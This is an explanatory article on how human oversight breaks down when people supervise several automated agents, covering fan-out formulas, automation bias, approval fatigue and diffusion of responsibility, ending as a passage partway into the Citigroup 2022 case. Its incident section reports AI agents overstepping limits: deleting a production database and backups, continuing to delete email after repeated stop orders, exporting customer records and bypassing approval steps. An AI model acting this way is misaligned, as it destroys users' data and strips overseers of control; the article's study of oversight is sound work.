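# How Control Fails When People and Several Automated Agents Run One System

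## People and several automated agents in control of one system

People and machines jointly control power grids, trading firms and air traffic. A few people work in a control room or at a desk, while a larger number of devices and programs act on the same system by tripping switches, sending orders to an exchange or holding aircraft at their altitude. Different companies usually built these machines, often in different decades, and no single plan covers them all. Since about 2023, software developers have built similar systems from language models, with several AI programs working on one task for one user. In any of these settings, control can fail because of how the people and machines affect one another, even when every machine works as designed and every person is competent.

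An *automated agent* is a machine controller or program that senses, decides and acts on a system without a person approving each step. Household thermostats and language models that edit code are both examples. An *operator* is a person with authority to direct, override or stop the automated agents. The operator sets goals for the agents, watches them and steps in when needed, which engineers call *supervisory control*.

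The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managers and their staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop held for the US National Research Council, gives the term a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer has its own sensors and means of acting, and it responds to new information with only blanket authorisation from the person. In the broad sense, the computer may do no more than process data for a display, or turn a command into detailed steps without checking the result. The operator may not be able to tell which is happening, because everything they see and do passes through the computer.

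Sheridan and Hennessy divide the operator's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it while making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning to plan better. Learning takes much longer than making adjustments. A lift attendant who presses "door open" to stop the doors closing on a passenger is exercising supervisory control in close to its simplest form.

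### The control loop

Any controller, human or machine, works in a loop. According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), it must have a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of the system, and a way to observe the system's state. A thermostat's goal is a set temperature, say 20 degrees. "Goal" here means only a state toward which the controller pushes the system, and implies no wish or intention. The thermostat's model holds the current temperature and a rule that the heater raises it. When the reading falls below 20, the thermostat switches the heater on. The sensor feeds back the rising temperature, the model updates, and the thermostat switches the heater off at 20. A person at a control panel runs the same loop with a mental model, as Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to analysing hazards. An air traffic controller's mental model is much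 larger than a thermostat's model but serves the same purpose.

Many control problems start with the controller's model of the system, because the controller responds to that model and the model can be wrong. Sensors may mislead. In some industrial plants, designers wired a valve's indicator to show that power had reached the valve, whether or not the valve had moved. Feedback may also come late. Leveson distinguishes the time before an actuator responds, the time the process takes to change, and the time between sensor readings. During any of these delays, the controller is using outdated information.

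A wrong model can lead to four kinds of bad control, even when no part is broken. The controller may give an unsafe command, fail to give a necessary one, give a sound command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or too late.

### Several controllers on one system

Suppose the thermostat's room also has an air conditioner set to 19 degrees, and the heater is set to 21. Between those temperatures both devices run, because the room is too cold for the heater's setting and too warm for the air conditioner's. Each device has a goal, a way of acting, a model and a working sensor. But the heater's model doesn't include the air conditioner, so the cold air affects its loop in the same way as an open window would. A person who inspects either device alone will find nothing wrong with it, and will only discover the fault by looking at both together or at the electricity bill.

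Larger systems have the same structure, with more at stake. Agents pursue separate goals, often for good reasons. Each has a partial model of the system, which usually leaves out the rules the others follow. They also run at different speeds. A program that reacts within a millisecond could act 60,000 times during the minute a person needs to make sense of the first alarm.

This is why Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system. An engineer can test how reliable a single valve is, but whether the valve is safe depends on what the rest of the plant is doing when it opens. Leveson draws on the ergonomist Jacques Leplat's idea that accidents are concentrated in two kinds of area. In an *overlap area*, two controllers act on the same process, like the heater and the air conditioner. In a *boundary area*, they run neighbouring processes that touch. Leplat described an iron and steel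 plant where a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. He also cited a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage happened where activities overlapped, although such areas made up only a small share of the total. The figure covers one industry and isn't adjusted for the hours people worked in each area, so it can't give a general rate, but it does suggest that shared control is disproportionately dangerous.

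How much an operator has to track depends on how the agents interact. *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics* (Lee, 2001) describes three situations. In the simplest, the operator has a few isolated pieces of automation that respond predictably to requests, and fills the gaps between them. In the next, several uncoordinated, loosely coupled agents change what they do in response to the operator, the environment and each other. In practice, the operator then has to check that the agents' combined actions make sense, as well as that each agent is working. Most power grids, trading desks and cockpits work this way.

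Lee's remaining situation is the swarm, in which hundreds of simple agents produce group behaviour that is hard to predict from the behaviour of one. An operator has to watch the group and the individuals at once, and too much attention to either level can let a problem grow at the other. In Lee's example of foraging ants, a colony that quickly builds a trail to food searches less thoroughly, and the balance depends on how strongly ants reinforce one another's trails and how much they wander at random. Someone supervising a similar swarm might have to adjust those two factors instead of telling any agent where to go. When Lee wrote, researchers had run experiments with people controlling two to ten agents.

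The operator's burden can grow much faster than the number of agents, because any two agents could affect each other. With *n* agents, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairwise interactions, so 5 agents have 10 pairs, 20 agents have 190, and 200 agents have 19,900. An operator who spent ten seconds thinking about each pair would need less than two minutes for 5 agents and more than half an hour for 20.

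The formula shouldn't be read as a measure of workload, because many pairs never interact and good designers keep them apart. It also leaves out problems that take three agents to produce. A chain of command doesn't necessarily reduce the number of pairs that matter. If one agent directs four others, there are only four lines of communication, but if all five edit the same files, any of them can still spoil another's work, so all ten pairs count.

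### Who controls what in four settings

In a grid control room, operators keep supply equal to demand and keep the power on each line within safe limits. They can order a plant to produce more, switch a line out, or cut off customers as a last resort. Below them, protective relays disconnect a faulty line in around a tenth of a second, regulators hold local voltage steady, and a central program sends power plants new output targets every few seconds. A relay usually responds only to conditions on the equipment it protects, so a disconnection that saves one line may push its load onto others.

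On a trading desk, people choose strategies, set risk limits, and can halt the programs that do the trading. One program may split a large order into small pieces while another quotes prices to buyers and sellers and a third offsets the firm's risk. Separate software blocks orders above a set size. The trading programs can interact without exchanging messages because each one's trades move the price that the others use as input. Other firms' programs interact with them in the same way, and the desk has no authority over those programs.

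An air traffic sector is a block of airspace in which a controller on the ground keeps aircraft a safe distance apart. Leveson and Thomas point out that airlines left to themselves might all try to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so traffic control has to manage traffic flow as well as safety. The controller talks to pilots, who direct autopilots and flight computers. Many aircraft also carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses signals exchanged with other aircraft to issue climb or descend instructions to the pilot. It works without the ground controller or the controller's computers.

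An AI agent team consists of several language-model agents working on one task, with separate contexts (the text each one has to work from) and often separate roles. *From Conversation to Orchestration* (Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes Microsoft's Magentic-One as a typical design, in which an "orchestrator" agent reads the user's request, makes a plan, and assigns parts of it to agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. The paper's own example is a team for an online seller, with one agent each for sales, negotiation, refunds and reviews, and a manager agent above them. Teams can be much larger, and developers call a very large one a swarm. Schömbs and colleagues call the user a composer, who sets the direction and leaves the details to the team. This is easier for the user, but it means dealing with the other agents through the manager. All six systems compared in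 the paper let the user set a task, but it lists a way to interrupt the work for only three, and a user who can't interrupt the work has little control over it.

### What automation leaves to people

An operator needs *situation awareness* to step in at the right moment, but automation tends to erode it. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits this definition to a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. With several agents, the operator needs this awareness of each agent's state and of how the agents affect one another.

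The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), starts from a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which tends to include the hardest cases, such as faults that nobody foresaw. The person the designer meant to remove therefore has to do the work that needs the most skill.

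The same automation makes that person less fit for the work. Manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without practice. An operator also needs a mental picture of the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that people about to take over manual control would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get the feel of the process. Someone who has to take over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time. Something has probably gone wrong with the process by then, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but is likely to be less skilled and busier.

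Operators can't be relied on to catch every fault by watching more carefully. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it can't correct any further. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has no good way to judge in real time whether those decisions are right.

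An operator is *out of the loop* when they have watched automation so passively that they are slow to take over or make mistakes when they do. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) describes experimental work by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated version. Strauch concluded that the problems Bainbridge identified remained unsolved more than three decades later.

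Manual control is not always better. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand when they had a single loop to control, and better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Operators with many loops to manage need automation's help but have the least attention to spare for checking it.

*Automation bias* is the habit of following automated advice, or assuming that nothing is wrong when the automation gives no alert, without checking other available evidence. An operator may carry out an instruction that another screen shows to be wrong, or may fail to act on a problem because no alarm has sounded. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of automation. They found that complacency arises when people have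 several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, conditions that are normal for a person in charge of many agents.

### The failure mechanisms

Operators with more agents than they can follow miss the ones that need help. *Fan-out* is the number of agents one person can supervise before performance suffers. *Responsibility diffusion* occurs when several people or agents could check the same thing, so each checks less. Two agents may give an operator opposite advice when nobody has set a *precedence rule*, which determines in advance whose instruction takes priority. A *mode* is a setting that determines how an agent interprets inputs and what it does by itself. *Mode confusion* means acting on a false belief about which mode is active or what it will do. Controllers that each keep a system steady alone can make it swing out of control when they work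 at the same time. Agents that use one another's output as input can enlarge a small error, or copy it until most of them share it. Any of these problems can start a *cascade*, a chain of failures in which each makes the next more likely.

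## How many agents one person can supervise

Roboticists began to measure fan-out because they wanted one user to run several robots at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, describe the robots as leverage for the user's attention. The amount of leverage depends on two times. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long an agent performs acceptably without attention. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use it as a measure of a robot's autonomy. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long one intervention takes, including the time the operator needs to work out what is wrong and decide what to do.

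### The fan-out formula

Each agent goes through a cycle. It works alone for NT, then needs the operator for IT, so a full cycle lasts NT + IT. The operator is busy with that agent for only IT of the cycle and can spend the rest on others. The number of interventions that fit into one cycle is therefore

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The 1 stands for the agent that the operator is dealing with while the others work.

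Suppose each agent runs for 10 minutes alone and each intervention takes 2 minutes. Then one operator can supervise FO = 10/2 + 1 = 6 agents. The operator spends minutes 0 to 2 on the first agent, minutes 2 to 4 on the second, and so on. The operator finishes with the sixth at minute 12, just as the first needs help again.

This timetable leaves the operator no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard the practical limit in the example is four agents, because each takes up a sixth of the operator's time, so four keep the operator busy 67 percent of the time and five would raise that to 83 percent.

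The timetable also assumes that no agent ever waits. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time belongs in the denominator because an agent performs below standard while it waits for help, just as it does while the operator is fixing it. If each intervention in the example also involves 2 minutes of waiting, the operator can supervise 10/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5 agents, down from 6.

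### Why agents wait

Some waiting is due to queues. An operator can solve only one hard problem at a time, so if two agents need help at once, one has to wait. This happens often even when the agents work independently. If the six agents above each need help a sixth of the time, and their requests come at random, then at any given moment there is about a 33 percent chance that no agent needs help, a 40 percent chance that one does, and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. The operator can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet.

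Agents also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that they need help, and this delay has no natural limit. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. They replanned routes when conditions changed and made sure the drones reached their targets on time. On average, a drone spent 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds waiting because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. Unnoticed problems made up 63 percent of all waiting time when there was little replanning to do, and 72 percent when there was a lot.

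The participants used four versions of the control software, with three people on each. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Adding the measured waiting times to the formula cut the predicted capacity by 36 percent for this version and by up to 67 percent for less effective software. Another version warned operators about upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues formed late in the mission.

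With three people per version, the differences between versions are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred that an operator had missed a problem when the operator did nothing while it existed, but some of that inaction may have been deliberate waiting. Because everyone had four drones, the reduced capacities are calculated rather than observed limits.

### Agents that fail together

The formula treats agents as identical and independent. If they share a network, a software version or a piece of airspace, one event can stop several of them, and their requests then arrive together. Suppose all six agents in the example stop at the same moment. The operator reaches the first immediately and the last after 10 minutes, so the average wait is 5 minutes. With each agent's neglect time and interaction time unchanged, the formula now gives 10/(2 + 5) + 1, or about 2.4 agents.

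When agents affect one another, an intervention can also create new work. For example, an operator who reroutes one vehicle may put it in another's path and so shorten the second vehicle's neglect time, an effect that an average measured on single agents won't show.

*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, finds older fan-out models too optimistic for another reason, which is that their variables mix up what a robot can do with how people behave. For instance, a robot might be able to run alone for 20 minutes, but a nervous user might check it every 5 minutes.

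The simple fan-out formula may be too pessimistic. In the simulations of *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, one person could always manage at least as many robots as the formula estimated. The number depended heavily on the order in which the person served the robots and on how much neglect and interaction times varied. But a good order only helps with robots that the operator knows are waiting, and the drone experiment suggests that operators often don't know which ones are.

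### Where operators direct their attention

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, looked for the limit directly by having sixteen people each run simulated search missions with two, four, six and eight robots. In each mission, they had eight minutes to collect 22 objects from a maze and get every robot out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, a stand-in for examining camera images. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

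Scores were highest with four to six robots. The number of objects collected peaked at about six, while the number of robots lost rose steadily with team size. Operators with eight robots could have done as well as with six by leaving two parked outside, but only three people did so. Most sent in more robots than they could look after and then spent the last minute trying to get them out. Spare agents can therefore reduce performance when the operator feels obliged to use them.

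Crandall and colleagues then tested whether software could direct an operator's attention better. They used the data on eight-robot teams to calculate which robots an operator should attend to first each minute, and predicted that following this order would raise the score by nearly three points. Twelve new participants ran eight robots in three ways: choosing robots themselves, choosing with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressing "Next" to get the robot the software selected.

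The scores didn't differ significantly among the three. When the software chose the robot, people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on it than when they chose for themselves, partly because they had to work out what it was doing. This extra time helped cancel the gain from the better order. A computer upgrade between the two studies had also made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15. That change alone was enough to make the original forecast wrong.

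With twelve participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Participants rated their workload lower when the software chose, but eight liked that version least, and eight preferred the highlighted recommendations. Several said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they would otherwise have missed. Such oversights cause the main kind of delay seen in the drone experiment.

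### When the assistant makes mistakes

An operator with too many agents can put another agent in charge of them, as designers of AI agent teams often do. The US Army Research Laboratory built such an assistant, called RoboLeader, to coordinate ground robots and suggest new routes when the battlefield changed. Chen, Barnes and Kenny, in *Effects of unreliable automation and individual differences on supervisory control*, studied the effects of its unreliable advice. Participants managed four robots while searching video feeds for hostile figures, watching gauges and answering spoken questions. RoboLeader was either 60 or 90 percent reliable, and its errors were either false alarms (suggesting unneeded changes) or misses (failing to suggest needed ones).

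The type of error RoboLeader made changed where people looked. When it was prone to misses, they had to watch the map for events it might have overlooked. They answered 30 to 40 percent of questions about the state of the mission correctly, compared with 16 to 26 percent when RoboLeader was prone to false alarms. But they found fewer of the targets in the video, 52 to 73 percent depending on the condition, compared with at least 72 percent with the false-alarm version. RoboLeader had taken over the route planning, but checking its work took attention away from the other tasks.

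The two 60 percent reliability conditions differed in more than the type of error. With misses, RoboLeader offered no route for eight of the ten events that required one. With false alarms, it handled all five real events and added four unnecessary suggestions. Some of the harm from misses may therefore reflect how little RoboLeader did in that condition. Operators also differed a good deal, and those with better spatial ability found more targets and made more of the necessary route changes. A fan-out figure is an average over operators, so a particular operator may fall well short of it.

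Each of these experiments used only one kind of agent, which is rare in a control room. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (2023), Xu, Yu and colleagues had twelve students monitor either one agent at a time or two at once, of the same or different types. One type recommended unmanned vehicles for a task, and the other kept a ship on its path. Moving from one agent to two raised the average workload score from 39.8 to 48.3 and lowered the score for situation awareness from 25.0 to 16.6. The students also reported being further out of the loop. Since the total number of tasks stayed the same, these changes came from having to follow both agents at once.

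Mixing types of agent seemed to make this worse. With two agents at once, students rated their situation awareness at 18.2 when the agents were alike and 15.1 when they differed. In a second experiment with 22 students, however, the type of agent had no significant effect on any measure. The effect of the number of agents is therefore much better supported than the effect of their type, although both rest on self-ratings.

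### Approving what AI agents do

Many AI agents ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file, and answering these requests is the intervention in the fan-out formula. Suppose a coding agent makes a request every three minutes and the user needs 30 seconds to read it properly. The formula gives FO = 180/30 + 1 = 7 agents. For a user who clicks "approve" after 3 seconds, it gives 61. The formula doesn't account for how carefully the user reads each request, so a careless supervisor appears to have nearly nine times the capacity of a careful one.

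Users have a strong incentive to become careless. If 99 requests out of 100 are harmless, reading all of them at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes and changes one decision. Users then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls *approval fatigue*. Too many alerts have the same effect. In 2022, one order by a Citigroup trader set off 711 warnings. More agents make more requests, but the user has no more time to read them.

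Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues review, they trust an agent to follow its plan and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These habits save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault. Mitchell and colleagues give no rates of approval or interruption, so we can't tell from their paper how many requests it takes before users stop reading them.

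*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of breakdown between agents and people. It classes an incident as low autonomy if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent acted by itself between points of user involvement. All 12 kinds of breakdown occurred in both the 453 low-autonomy incidents and the 242 high-autonomy ones.

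Wang and colleagues conclude that a user's options depend heavily on how much the agent completes before the user is next involved. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so the same model can fail differently on the same task. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had only been able to report back, he would have received a list instead.

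A long interval between checks can remove the chance to intervene. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Neglect time is an average, so it is a poor guide to such an agent, which may work well for weeks and then do irreversible damage faster than anyone can read a warning. In another case, a director of alignment at Meta saw an agent deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had deleted more than 200 messages.

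An approval step doesn't necessarily keep a person in control. Wang and colleagues found that an agent may skip the step, or that the one operation that matters may not require approval. In one incident, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records because nobody had to approve the export. An agent may also inherit permissions that let it bypass a required approval. Even when the step works as designed, the person may approve every request.

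The incident counts can't show how common any of this is, because the databases contain only what journalists and others reported. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw the failure but had no time to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy. But the high-autonomy cases are mostly recent, so comparing autonomy levels partly means comparing older and newer products. The counts also can't show which kind of human involvement helps most, because Wang and colleagues grouped users who approved a plan in advance with users who only saw a summary afterwards.

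### Whether supervision erodes the supervisor's skill

Fan-out estimates hold the operator's ability constant. Mitchell and colleagues argue that operators' ability declines as they supervise agents: "Oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills to the judgement that users of AI agents need. People who delegate a task gather less evidence and ask fewer questions. Over time they become worse at judging the agent's work, and beginners may never learn to judge it. Interventions then take longer or catch fewer errors, just as the agents become capable enough for users to run more of them.

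Training agents on signals from users, such as approvals, may create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training will favour output that is easy to approve, which makes careful reading even less likely. This can happen without developers intending it, as long as training rewards approval and the output users approve isn't always correct.

The evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker than the evidence for inattention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiments. It cites developers who reported difficulty staying engaged, and brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. But writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent, and recording people while they use a tool doesn't measure what they can later do without it. Developers also take shortcuts,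 but a person may skip a check they are still able to do. To demonstrate skill loss, researchers would need to follow people over months, test them without the agent, and compare them with a similar group who had kept doing the work by hand.

A habit of inattention can be dangerous even if the skill survives. Wang and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. He presumably still knew how to steer, but on his last trip his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry that was crossing the road.

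Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already under way. Authorising those actions is harder than evaluating search results, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

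Another objection is that better displays will solve the problem. Xu and colleagues' second experiment offers some support for this. When the agents showed the reasoning behind their recommendations and warnings, the students' accuracy rose from about 75 to 82 percent, and their workload fell. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, but say that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. They also argue that no display will prevent the fatigue of a long session. The students worked through only short sets of tasks, so the experiment didn't test this claim.

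Some of the measures that Mitchell and colleagues recommend would also test their claim. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's output and record how many its reviewers catch, or track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. A falling catch rate would show that oversight was getting worse. Having the same reviewers do some of the work unaided would help show whether they had lost the skill or only stopped checking.

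## How responsibility spreads among human supervisors

An organisation can add a second supervisor in case the first misses a fault, just as engineers fit a spare pump. Unlike pumps, though, people often do less when they know that someone else is on the job.

People use the phrase "diffusion of responsibility" for several different problems. Supervisors may put in less effort because others are also watching, which psychologists call *social loafing*. A duty may be assigned to nobody, so even conscientious staff leave it undone because each believes it is someone else's. And after an accident, the public or an investigator may blame a person who had little control over what happened. Loafing and unclear duties help cause failures, while misplaced blame affects who bears the consequences and what the organisation fixes.

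### Witnesses to an emergency

Research on diffusion of responsibility began with an experiment in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat in separate rooms and joined what they believed was a group discussion over an intercom. One of the speakers then appeared to have an epileptic seizure. Some students believed that nobody else could hear it, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening. Those who believed others were listening felt less personal responsibility and were slower to report the seizure. According to *Bystander apathy*, a page in an online psychology text, 85 percent of students responded when they believed they were the only witness, compared with 31 percent when they believed four others were listening.

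If five witnesses each independently have a 31 percent chance of responding, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent. So the person having the seizure would be no better off with five witnesses than with one. The students couldn't see or hear what the other witnesses were doing, which is also true of supervisors who watch the same system from different rooms.

Later work has narrowed the finding. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies and sometimes reversed. It also cites CCTV footage from three countries showing that bystanders intervened in nine out of ten public incidents. The CCTV result is compatible with some diffusion, because a large crowd may well contain one person who acts even if each member is less likely to.

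In recent questionnaires, the effect is small or inconsistent. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence* compared about 800 people who imagined being the only witness with about 750 who imagined being one of several. Those who imagined several witnesses thought a bystander had slightly less responsibility, but they were no less willing to call the police. In *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, the presence of others lowered people's willingness to help in two of four ways. Both studies asked people what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

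*Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help when they noticed someone more competent nearby. This finding may matter more in control rooms, where a supervisor usually has a competent colleague and a machine that is right nearly all the time.

### Two people monitoring one machine

A seizure is sudden and obvious, whereas a supervisor may watch a screen for hours while nothing goes wrong. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether people loaf in that situation too. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. One task was to check an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and proposed what to do. A full check meant opening two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner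 at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of them, and people with a partner each checked 85. Together, pairs covered 125 diagnoses, counting any that either member checked, but the gain of 13 over a single person wasn't statistically significant. Pairs were ahead for about the first eight minutes. Then the people working alone began to check more, and the pairs' advantage almost vanished.

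The participants who checked less didn't report being less motivated, so a manager couldn't have identified them by asking about their motivation. The study was too small to rule out a modest advantage for pairs. Because the automatic system never made a mistake, the study measured checks rather than faults caught.

In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who monitored automation in pairs made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and even a pair's combined score was no better than one person's. When people in pairs expected individual feedback afterwards, they checked about as much as those working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. This suggests that people make less effort when they think nobody will know what they personally contributed, and that working in pairs does no harm by itself.

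Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights with faulty automation, and found that imposed accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only by looking back through the data, so those pilots may already have been more careful.

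Adding a second person doesn't reliably reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with individuals on a simulated flying task. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Crews missed events and followed wrong instructions as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but not to miss fewer events. Social loafing may not explain the crews' results, because the second crew member also had multiplication problems to work through, and the experiment didn't measure how closely each person watched the instruments.

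### How much a second watcher adds

If two supervisors each catch 70 percent of faults, and their misses are independent, they will both miss a given fault 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so together they will catch 91 percent.

If sharing the job lowers each watcher's catch rate to *p*, and their misses are independent, the pair's catch rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)². This is lower than one watcher's 70 percent when (1 − *p*)² is more than 0.3, or *p* is below about 45 percent. Two people therefore do worse than one only if sharing lowers each watcher's catch rate by more than a third.

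The loss in Cymek's 2018 experiments was smaller than that. After a 25 percent loss, each watcher would catch 52.5 percent of faults instead of 70 percent, and two independent watchers would still catch 77 percent between them. If real pairs do no better than one person after such a loss, it is probably because both people tend to miss the same faults.

To include this, let *r* be the correlation between the two watchers' misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a fault is then

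(1 − *p*)² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

| Each watcher catches | Pair catches, *r* = 0 | Pair catches, *r* = 0.3 | Pair catches, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| 52.5% | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| 45% | 70% | 62% | 55% |

With a 25 percent loss of effort and a correlation of 0.3, the pair catches 70 percent, so the company pays for a second supervisor and gains nothing. Correlations like this arise easily because two supervisors often look at the same display, rely on the same alarm software and have had the same training. If the display leaves out a fault, neither will see it, however hard they try.

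Adding still more people can make a crew less reliable. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each new member lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 percent. Crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. For example, suppose one person catches 90 percent of faults and each extra member lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Crews of two and three then catch about 94 percent, but a crew of four catches 91 percent and a crew of five only 83 percent.

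### Inspecting parts after a robot

In many factories, people share monitoring with a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person had looked at. One group inspected unmarked boards, and the other inspected boards on which a robot arm had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session but missed five in the last quarter.

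People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for people working after the robot. The two groups uncovered about the same area, took about as long, and felt equally responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an employer who records only how long inspectors spend on each board won't notice the problem.

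The evidence for this is fairly weak. The published test gives a p-value of 0.029, but a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the robot's partners saw red marks on the boards, so the marks may have drawn their eyes away from unmarked defects even if they were trying just as hard.

The robot also made the inspection much better. It marked 91 of the 96 defects and its human partner found about two-thirds of the other five, so fewer than two of the 96 would have got past both. A person working alone missed about one in five. The partner's misses therefore lost some of the benefit of a second check, but far from all of it.

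Similar losses occur when both inspectors are human. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. Second inspectors who saw that their partner rarely made mistakes checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

### Sharing robots without assigned roles

Loafing can occur even when everyone knows their job. A different problem arises when operators share a set of agents and nobody has decided who looks after which. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 16 people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, directing simulated robots that searched for bombs and mines. Partners saw the same map and could message each other, but the researchers did not assign them separate roles.

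Each member of a pair operated more than 35 percent fewer robots than a person working alone. In the version with mines, solo operators found 28 mines on average and pairs found about 30 between them, so the second operator added very little to the number found.

Loafing does not explain all of this. With only six bomb-finding robots and five buildings, an extra operator had little left to do in part of the experiment. Mines also became harder to find and less important to clear as the search went on. Whetten and colleagues call this change in the task "task diffusion", which is separate from people leaving work to each other. People working in pairs also felt less time pressure and answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander in the version with mines, so they had attention to spare.

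The pairs that divided the work did better. In many of them, without being told to, one person took charge of most of the mine search while the other searched buildings. Pairs that split the mine-clearing robots more unevenly found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. Clear ownership may have helped, although more capable pairs may also have been quicker to divide the work.

### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

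The trader whose order set off 711 warnings was in a position to stop it, and so were two teams at Citigroup's London business whose job was to watch trading as it happened. Two UK regulators investigated the case, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe it almost minute by minute.

At 08:48 on a bank holiday in Britain, the Algorithmic Service Desk, which monitored orders from Citigroup's own traders, handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk because its staff were on leave. The Electronic Execution desk usually monitored orders from outside clients, but staff had a general understanding that it would step in at such times.

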